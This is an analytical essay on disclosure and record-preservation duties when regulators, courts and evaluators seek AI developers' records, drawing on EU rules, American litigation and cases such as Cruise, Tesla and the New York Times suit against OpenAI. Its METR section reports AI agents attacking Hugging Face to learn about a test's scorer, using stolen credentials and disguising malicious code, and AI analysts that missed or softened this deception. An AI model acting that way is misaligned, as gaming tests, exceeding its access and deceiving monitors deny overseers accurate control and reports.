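A regulator with legal powers does not need to win the developer's trust, but the European Commission must still state its purpose when it formally requests information under the AI Act. An evaluator that depends on the developer's consent should state all seven items. It should also publish its funding, conflicts of interest and tools, because they affect how much readers should trust its findings. None of these disclosures requires the requester to name a whistleblower or reveal which employee it suspects.

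### How researchers apply for platform data in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires researchers to disclose much of this. Article 40 gives them a legal route to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, so that they can study risks such as election interference. It covers an AI developer only if one of the developer's services falls into those categories. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

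1. The researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*
2. The researcher shows that they belong to a research organization, declares that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and discloses its funding, including the amounts and any grant applications still under review. They also promise to publish the results free of charge.
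3. The researcher describes the data, explains why the project needs it, and sets out the security and privacy risks and how they will reduce them. If the data is also available elsewhere, they must justify asking the platform for it.
4. The coordinator normally has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with the dates and conditions of access, and publishes a summary. In setting the conditions, it considers how long the researcher will keep the data and how they will destroy it.
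5. The platform supplies the data with documents that explain it, such as a log of changes. Alternatively, it can ask the coordinator to amend the request because it doesn't have the data or because access would create a significant vulnerability.

The main advantage of this procedure is that a regulator, rather than the platform, judges the researcher's disclosures. A platform might be tempted to find them inadequate. Under the European Commission's regulation, a platform's commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

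Platforms must also publish a catalog of their data, which need not be complete, so that researchers have some idea what to ask for. AI evaluators usually have no such catalog, and a developer that won't describe its records can't fairly complain that a request for them is vague.

The procedure is too slow for records that will soon be deleted. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could do so long before the coordinator decides. There is also little evidence yet that the procedure works smoothly. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) warned that legal, technical and organizational barriers still hindered research under Article 40.

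### Asking a court without telling the developer

A requester who fears that a developer will delete its logs can ask a court to order the developer to keep them. Sometimes the requester applies without telling the developer, since a warning would give the developer time to delete the logs. American lawyers call this an ex parte application.

In an ex parte proceeding, the judge hears only one side. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, a commentary on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d), explains that the judge depends wholly on the applicant's lawyer for the facts. The rule therefore requires the lawyer to disclose all material facts they know that will help the judge make an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse." *When Is Disclosure of 'Bad Facts' Required?* notes that this is an exception to a lawyer's usual duty to argue zealously for the client. English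 courts impose a similar duty, called full and frank disclosure.

The American rule is a model that takes effect only where a state adopts it. The version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch follows it closely. The version from North Dakota Courts leaves out the word "material" and requires the lawyer to disclose all known facts that will enable an informed decision. The difference may be small in practice, since a fact that helps a judge decide is usually material.

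Suppose a hospital is suing a developer whose agent deleted 600 patient appointments. The hospital's lawyer knows that the developer normally deletes logs after 30 days, so the relevant ones would expire on Friday. But last week the developer's lawyer wrote to say that the company had stopped deleting logs from the hospital's account. An honest application without notice would go as follows:

1. The hospital's lawyer tells the judge which logs the hospital needs, when they would normally expire, and why warning the developer could be dangerous.
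2. The lawyer then shows the judge the developer's letter, even though it suggests that the logs are safe and that there is no need for secrecy.
3. The lawyer explains why the hospital still wants an order. Perhaps the promise leaves out error logs that the developer stores separately, or nobody has confirmed that the engineers acted on it.
4. The judge decides with both sets of facts in view. The judge might refuse the order, limit it to the error logs, or tell the lawyer to notify the developer and come back the next day.

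If the lawyer left out the letter, the judge would wrongly think that only an immediate order could save the logs, even if everything else in the application were true. Once the developer produced the letter, the judge would have good reason to cancel the order and to doubt the lawyer's other claims.

The model rule covers only facts the lawyer knows, so if the developer had sent its promise to a hospital manager who never forwarded it, the lawyer could omit the promise without breaking the rule. A duty to make a reasonable search, like the one the UK's Insurance Act imposes on businesses buying insurance, would at least push the lawyer to ask the hospital's staff.

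The duty to disclose is strict when the developer has no chance to reply. An auditor negotiating openly with a developer doesn't need to make the developer's arguments for it, but should still volunteer facts about itself that the developer can't easily discover, such as a contract with a rival.

### What METR told its readers

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack includes several disclosures of this kind. OpenAI already knew about most of them, so they mainly benefited the public.

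METR estimated that it had used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 for each transcript. This matters because few nonprofits could easily replace that sum, so the company under investigation largely determined how much evidence METR could analyze. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could work, and at METR's request it raised the limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. OpenAI was generous, but a less cooperative company could slow an investigation without withholding any records.

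METR also disclosed that its need for good relations with developers had affected some of its judgment calls. This matters because METR edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. A reader might reasonably give more weight to the report's numbers than to its praise for OpenAI's openness.

Most importantly, the party seeking access should disclose who or what read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's staff checked what they could, but often had to defer to the agents' judgment.

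Some of the AI analysts' errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

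GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. This matters most for findings that something was rare or absent. For example, METR reported that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, but an overly charitable AI analyst might have missed such reasoning.

The reliance on AI also affects one of the report's main conclusions, that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the test's scorer. Part of the evidence comes from AI analysts, which tagged 97 of 100 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and judged this to be the main motive of about 60. METR said it had no time to inspect these results carefully. METR also quoted agents' own reasoning in support, so the conclusion may well be right, but the 60% figure is less certain than one that someone had checked by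 hand.

METR argued that people could not have done the same work in six days, which seems right given the volume. An investigator in the same position could make the disclosure more useful by checking a random sample of the AI's classifications and publishing the error rate. If a person disagreed with 10 of 50 classifications, readers would know much better how far to trust the rest.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules on auditors' independence, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. Disclosing payments alone would miss METR's main conflict of interest, which is that it wants future access. The rule against shopping around would do more to address that conflict, because an evaluator has less reason to soften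 a report if the company can't easily switch to a friendlier evaluator.

### Keeping the tests secret

An evaluator that discloses too much in advance may spoil its own test. If a developer knows the questions, it can train the model to answer them, and the score then shows little about how the model handles anything else. The questions can also get into the training data by accident. In cybersecurity and similar fields, the questions may contain information that would be dangerous if leaked.

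*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) formally defines a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator needs information that the developer wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need training data that the developer considers a trade secret, while the developer's security staff want to see test questions that the evaluator must keep hidden.

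Advance notice is less of a problem for old records than for models, because retraining can't change what an agent has already done. But a developer can still choose which records to send. METR told OpenAI on August 13 what data and information it would need to check whether the transcripts were complete, but waited until its third visit to draw, at random, the 100 messages it would trace. If OpenAI had known which messages those were, it could have supplied the transcripts behind them and left out others. An auditor can use METR's approach with most records by disclosing the method in advance and keeping the sample secret until the developer has delivered everything.

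Tests on models are harder to protect, and most of the proposed safeguards favor the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe tools that let evaluators study parts of a model's internals without direct access to its weights. They also recommend logging which files evaluators open and what they do. Both measures protect the developer's secrets, but if the developer runs the tools and keeps the logs, it may be able to see exactly what the evaluator is testing. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. The EU can address this by having a developer switch off such logging, but private evaluators lack that power.

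Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This also protects the developer more than the auditor, especially if the auditors must use the developer's computers. They also suggest having an AI system summarize material too sensitive to share. METR's experience is a reason for caution, because an auditor who saw only the summary of the malicious submission to Hugging Face might not have realized that it was deceptive.

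Cryptography could in principle protect both sides' secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where the evaluator's test could run on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. But Charnock and colleagues say these tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

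A simpler compromise is for the evaluator to show its tests only to a few of the developer's security staff, who could check them for danger but would have to keep them from the people training the model. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to enforce this, so it should save its most valuable questions for a test the developer can't observe. After the test, the evaluator has less reason to keep its methods secret and should explain them in enough detail for the developer to point out mistakes before publication.

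## Whether accurate answers to narrow questions are enough

A developer can answer every question truthfully and still leave the requester with a false belief. People who want developers to be required to volunteer information expect this to happen often. Those who would require only accurate answers can reply that in the worst scandals the company's answers were wrong anyway.

Four disputes help test these claims. Two involve cars rather than chatbots or agents, but the manufacturers held the safety records in much the same way.

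### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The fullest account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate how Cruise dealt with officials. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on October 3.

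One of those briefings was for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA had asked beforehand for a video and for details of how the car moved before and after the impact. Cruise's staff, who described the dragging in their notes as the "biggest issue candidly", prepared an answer about it. They planned to play the full 45-second video and give that answer only if an official raised the subject.

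The presenter's internet connection kept failing, so the officials did not see the video clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. One of its lawyers told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

Some of what Cruise did say may also have misled officials. According to notes of the meeting, an official asked whether Cruise's remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the car's sensors could. The presenter answered yes to both. Federal prosecutors later said the car had pulled over because its detection system had missed her. The presenter may have been describing the moments after the car's final stop, but an official could easily have concluded that the car had detected her and stayed still.

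Some participants also remembered the presenter saying that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably explaining why emergency crews had told Cruise not to move it. The remark came close to a half-truth, because he didn't add that the car had already moved.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. At 2:37 it submitted a written report that left out the dragging, although NHTSA's rules required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging, and nobody who reviewed it discussed whether to include it. Some employees later argued that the rule covered only the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, and the word "post-crash" makes the employees' reading hard to defend. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its 10-day report, and included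 it in the 30-day report only after consulting General Motors.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance program and report on it annually. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million that September, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. CarPro reports that NHTSA also required a plan for improving Cruise's crash reporting.

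Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence so far did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The law firm had interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The admission is better evidence than the finding of Cruise's intent in the written report, which was the subject of the charge, but it does not establish what Cruise intended in its other dealings with officials.

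The state regulators' complaints are less settled. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and alleged that Cruise had shown it only part of the video. Cruise's staff said they had played the whole video, and a forensic review could not determine which version the department had seen. According to InsideEVs, the utilities commission claimed that Cruise had initially withheld information about the dragging and given the commission no video. Cruise's staff said the commission had declined an offer to see it.

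Cruise breached an existing duty to answer NHTSA accurately. The agency's standard question covered the period when the dragging happened, so prosecutors did not need a duty to volunteer information. But NHTSA learned about the dragging from the video, where it was visible in one of nine camera views, rather than from Cruise's answer.

A duty to volunteer information would have mattered more in the state briefings. An official who had just watched a car hit someone and stop would have had little reason to ask whether it had started again, though one Cruise employee defended the company's approach by arguing that NHTSA could have asked more questions. Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive" and "nontransparent".

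### Tesla's missing crash data

On April 25, 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot", a package of data that Tesla can use to make a video of what the car detected. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and, from May 2023, requested the crash data and this video. Tesla found footage from the car's front camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had never received the complete snapshot. But the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers since the day of the crash, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

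The plaintiffs discovered this only because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, which they obtained in August 2024. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found key crash data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

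Tesla admitted it had possessed the snapshot but denied hiding it. It said it had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found neither. It therefore concluded that the car had never sent the data. Tesla's lawyer later called the company's handling of the data "clumsy".

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot and had persuaded a police investigator not to ask for it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its servers. Tesla also withdrew a service technician's testimony that he had not powered on the Autopilot computer during the police inspection, because other evidence contradicted it.

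In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had willfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She refused to rule against Tesla without a trial or to treat Autopilot as defective. She thought such severe penalties required strong evidence of bad faith, and three months before the trial, the plaintiffs had received everything they requested. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for obtaining and testing the data.

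That August, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million. The verdict did not establish that Tesla hid the data, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentioned the suggestions that data had been deleted while discussing the punitive damages. An unnamed person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict.

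She refused in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Curley (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*) reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, rather than any defect in the car, had caused the crash.

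Whether Tesla breached a duty to answer accurately depends on how strict the duty is. Its false answer would break a rule that required correct answers or a careful search, but not a rule against knowingly false statements if, as Bloom found, the failure was negligent. The EU can fine AI developers for negligent answers, but the American crime of making a false statement to the federal government requires the speaker to know the statement is false.

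Requiring Tesla to explain how it had searched would have helped. If the plaintiffs had known from the start that Tesla was relying on two identifiers, their experts might have suggested another way to look for the files. "We searched under these two identifiers and found nothing" is also more accurate than "we don't have it". Requiring Tesla just to volunteer more data would not have produced the snapshot, because a company can't offer data it believes it doesn't have.

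The parties disagreed about what the plaintiffs had asked for. After a hearing in March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and videos it had, but the parties could not agree on a written version of his instruction. Tesla later argued that the hearing had not concerned the snapshot at all. Bloom rejected this argument because Tesla needed the snapshot to make the video. A company that interprets each request as narrowly as possible could do the same with AI transcripts. For example, it could deny having a table of failed runs when it holds the logs needed to make one.

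### The Adams estate's request for chats

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and turned him against her.

The estate also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide Soelberg's full chat logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Some of his chats are public, but Fortune (2025) reported that none of them includes a specific conversation about killing himself or his mother. A full history would show whether he discussed either in his last days, but the alleged refusal does not prove that he did.

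According to the estate's complaint, as summarized in Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason for refusing. The article also relays an Ars Technica report that OpenAI has no clear policy on users' data after they die. Responding publicly to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking.

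OpenAI has itself argued that complete chat histories matter. In November 2025, it was defending a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that a "full reading" of his chat history showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI may have good reasons to release chats in one case and not in another, but the Adams estate can't do a similar reading because it has only part of the chat history.

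The estate's allegation, even if true, does not show that the company breached a duty to answer accurately. A company that openly refuses a request has not given a false answer, and the family knows what is missing. The duty might not even apply, because a family's request is not official until a court backs it.

A duty to volunteer material facts about the records would help a little. OpenAI could state which dates the surviving chats cover, whether Soelberg deleted any, and whether it has stopped further deletion. The family would then know whether the final conversations still exist, but it needs a right of access to read them. The privacy issues also differ from those in the copyright cases against OpenAI, where the disputed ChatGPT logs contain conversations of people unconnected with the lawsuits.

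### The Medicare portal breach

Accurate answers to narrow questions can leave out problems that nobody has asked about. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a breach of an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later.

If no Australian official asked OpenAI about the breach during that time, the company did not violate a duty to answer accurately. Only a duty to volunteer information or an incident-reporting rule could have required it to disclose the breach sooner. We cannot conclude from the dates that OpenAI was concealing anything, since it may have needed time to confirm what had happened.

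A duty to volunteer information would need a deadline to be effective. If OpenAI learned of the breach on August 31, it would have met a 15-day deadline like California's but missed a 72-hour one like New York's. If it learned on August 1, it would have missed both. A short deadline would help preserve records as well as protect security, because officials who don't know about a breach have no reason to stop their own server logs from expiring.

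| Case | Proved or admitted | Alleged or disputed | Which duty would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Cruise gave NHTSA a false written report. | Which video state officials saw | Cruise had already breached a duty to answer NHTSA accurately. A duty to volunteer would have helped in the briefings. |
| Tesla | Tesla had the data and negligently failed to find it. | Whether anyone at Tesla deliberately hid or deleted data | Tesla breached a duty to answer correctly, but not one that forbids only knowing falsehoods. It would have helped if Tesla had explained its search. |
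| Adams | The lawsuit had established nothing about the logs when the estate filed it. | Whether OpenAI wrongly withheld the full chat history | Volunteering facts about the logs would have helped slightly, but the family mainly needs access. |
| Medicare | OpenAI learned in August and told the government on September 10. | Whether it could have told the government sooner | Only a duty to volunteer or report would have applied, unless an official had already asked. |

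### Why known cases are a poor sample

These cases show how a requester can be misled, but not how often. Omissions become known only when someone discovers them, and these discoveries depended partly on luck. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they made a last attempt to find it. If the highway patrol had thrown away the car's computers, Tesla's statement that it had no snapshot might still look accurate.

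AI agents may leave fewer traces than crashed cars do. A crashed car contains a second copy of some of its data, which the police can keep, but an agent that runs on the developer's own computers may leave no such copy. Serious harm also attracts lawyers, journalists and regulators, so the public is much more likely to hear about a missing record of a death than about an omission that distorted a routine safety test.

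Known cases probably also make a duty to answer accurately look more useful than it is, because outsiders can detect a wrong answer more easily than silence. Suppose companies mislead requesters 100 times, 50 times with wrong answers and 50 times by staying silent. If outsiders discover ten of the wrong answers but only one of the silences, the duty would cover ten of the 11 known cases, or about 91%, but only half of all 100.

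## Whether records should be kept when privacy calls for deletion

Tesla's crash data survived in the car, but when a developer deletes a chatbot log, there may be no other copy. Still, developers often have good reasons to delete. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and someone who presses "delete" expects the conversation to disappear. A thief could steal any conversation the developer keeps, and a court could order the developer to hand it over.

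Data protection law often favors deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it and lets people ask for its erasure. It has exceptions, including for legal claims, so it does not always require deletion.

Privacy matters less for some safety records than for others. A developer that tests an agent on invented tasks collects little personal information and can keep the transcripts for years at little risk. A transcript may still contain another company's data if the agent broke into its systems. Deciding whether to keep users' conversations is harder.

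### How a 12-day negotiation can cost a week of logs

Suppose an agent misbehaves for ten days, and its developer automatically deletes each day's logs after 30 days. An outside investigator asks for the logs on day 25, counting from the start of the incident. The two sides then spend 12 days agreeing on confidentiality, publication and other terms, and nobody switches off the deletion.

| Day | What happens | Days of the incident still in the logs |
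|---|---|---|
| 10 | The incident ends. | 10 |
| 25 | The investigator asks for the logs. | 10 |
| 31 | The first day's logs expire. | 9 |
| 37 | The two sides agree on terms. | 3 |
| 40 | The last day's logs expire. | 0 |

The investigator gets the logs from days 8, 9 and 10, which may show what the agent was doing by the end but not how the incident began. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, for example, if the lawyers negotiating the terms didn't know about the deletion schedule.

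A warning would have been most useful at the first contact. If the developer had said on day 25 that the first logs would expire in six days, the investigator could have asked for a hold before discussing anything else, and saved all ten days of logs. With the same warning on day 36, the investigator could have saved only four.

A duty to volunteer material facts would require a warning about deletion. Under a duty only to answer accurately, an official would have to ask about it, so the first question should be "When will you delete these records?" Access by contract would not protect the records before day 37, because no contract exists until then. The two sides could cover that period with a one-line agreement to stop deletion while they negotiate.

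### Preservation in American lawsuits

In an American federal lawsuit, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues. It comes from earlier court decisions and applies once a party reasonably expects litigation. That party must then stop routine deletion of relevant records, which lawyers call a litigation hold. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure add three steps:

1. **Early discussion.** Rule 26(f) requires the two sides to confer early in the case, discuss any issues about preserving evidence, and give the court their views. This can happen weeks after the suit begins, so a plaintiff worried about 30-day deletion should write to the developer sooner.
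2. **Naming what a party will not search.** Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a party need not provide electronic records from sources it identifies as not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost. If the other side challenges this, the party must prove the burden, and the court can still order it to provide the records for good cause. Identifying a source does not give the party permission to delete it.
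3. **Consequences of loss.** Rule 37(e) tells judges what they can do when a party has failed to preserve electronic records.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists three findings a judge must make before applying Rule 37(e): the party should have preserved the records because it anticipated litigation, it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them through further exchange of evidence. The older rule generally protected a party whose records were lost through the "routine, good faith operation" of a computer system, as the marked-up text in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* shows. Since 2015, a company that expects a lawsuit has had less excuse for leaving automatic deletion on.

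If the loss of records harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party that lost the records intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable to that party, or decide the whole case against it.

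Suppose a customer harmed in the ten-day incident writes to the developer on day 25, threatening to sue. If the developer then lets the first seven days' logs expire, a judge would probably find that it should have kept them. But if the customer has copies, the logs do not count as lost under the rule. If the customer first writes on day 45, and the developer had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule did not require it to keep the logs when they expired.

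A separate legal duty to keep the logs, such as the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems, could strengthen the customer's case. *Rule 37(e)*, a commentary in the journal Judicature, explains that ignoring such a duty may suggest intent if the party knew of it and usually obeyed it. A court may also conclude from the duty that the party should have foreseen a lawsuit by someone the duty protects.

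These rules protect only parties to a lawsuit. An evaluator working by consent cannot ask a judge for sanctions when logs disappear.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its works. Other news organizations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs partly to find out how often it reproduces their articles. Someone investigating whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice would need the same logs.

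An early dispute was about the plaintiffs' own research. OpenAI had given them two virtual machines (simulated computers) to search its training data, and on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased search data from one of them. According to the plaintiffs' letter, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in New York Times Copyright Lawsuit*, OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. Without those, the plaintiffs could not use the results to show where OpenAI had used their articles.

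In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that the Times had asked for the change that wiped the folder structure and had been storing its searches incorrectly on a temporary drive. "No actual data was lost," it says, because the Times could run the searches again. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who was at fault and how much the repeated work mattered. Plaintiffs have to preserve records too, and OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

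In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order OpenAI to preserve them all. She asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations".

By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep those conversations without a court order. It had told the court only that it had not retained a "fraction" of all conversations on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, and the plaintiffs submitted information suggesting that the number was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 therefore required OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for their deletion. A more precise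 answer than "fraction" would have given the judge a better basis for limiting the order, though it might not have prevented it.

The next day, OpenAI wrote to Wang that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. It also argued that the deleted conversations would add little to the tens of billions it already kept.

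On May 16, Wang rejected the request to reconsider. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times' paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did this, the surviving conversations would give a misleading picture, and OpenAI had not addressed that possibility.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations, or one in 10,000, reproduce a news article. If users delete 60% of those 1,000 conversations but only 5% of the others, the surviving logs will show a rate of about one in 24,000. Taking a random sample of the surviving logs would not correct this error.

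At a hearing on May 27, Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that the user data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on June 3, calling the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented". Stein upheld it on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were infringing copyright.

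The court ordered an exercise to sample the data and look for effects of deletion, which could provide stronger evidence than inference. The public version of the plaintiffs' later motion for sanctions redacts the result. Outsiders still do not know whether the deleted conversations differed much from the others, even though that possible difference was one of the main reasons for keeping them.

The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty as of September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. European privacy law is a likely reason for the exception, which the order did not explain. OpenAI also had to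 keep future logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites the plaintiffs had named. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

Keeping a conversation affects privacy less than letting an opponent in a lawsuit read it. The plaintiffs asked OpenAI for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which they accepted as a first step.

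OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the matching conversations, but the plaintiffs wanted all 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the plaintiffs' experts planned to study how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it attributed invented material to the news organizations. A search for the text of real articles could miss invented ones. The experts would also need the conversations without news content to calculate how common the problem was.

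In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after de-identification (removing details that could identify someone). In a filing to Stein that December, OpenAI (2025) called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information a US district court had ever ordered, and argued that its scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case. News Plaintiffs (2025), the news organizations suing OpenAI, had already called the company's privacy concern "a pretext" for withholding evidence.

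On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld the order. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, he considered users' privacy interests sincere but thought three safeguards protected them: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. He also distinguished the conversations from wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted" them to OpenAI. The ruling also upheld Wang's refusal to let OpenAI search the sample first, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

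Stein's safeguards are more convincing than his comparison with wiretaps. A person who types a medical question into ChatGPT chooses to send it to OpenAI, but may not expect a newspaper's experts to read it.

By then, OpenAI had handed over a version so heavily redacted that Wang called it unusable. It contained more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation by Wang's calculation. OpenAI said it had used an AI redaction tool with additional layers. It supplied a less redacted version on January 22, but the plaintiffs had lost more than five weeks of the two months left for gathering evidence.

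*OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes* (Whitford, 2026) reported that in February the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had another store of conversations, and Wang told the company to clarify what it held. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs that predate a filter meant to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she postponed a decision on sanctions.

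### The motion for sanctions

On July 9, 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a motion accusing OpenAI of obstruction. They said the company had deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, including some after the May 2025 order. They also said it had replaced about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample, partly because it had deleted them and partly because of a processing error. They argued that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online.

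The plaintiffs also alleged that OpenAI had told the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs, although it had already built tools to do so. If that is true, OpenAI might have been able to preserve only the relevant conversations, and the court would have had less reason to override millions of users' deletions. But a tool that can search tens of millions of conversations may not work on tens of billions, and much of the evidence about what OpenAI's tools could do is under seal.

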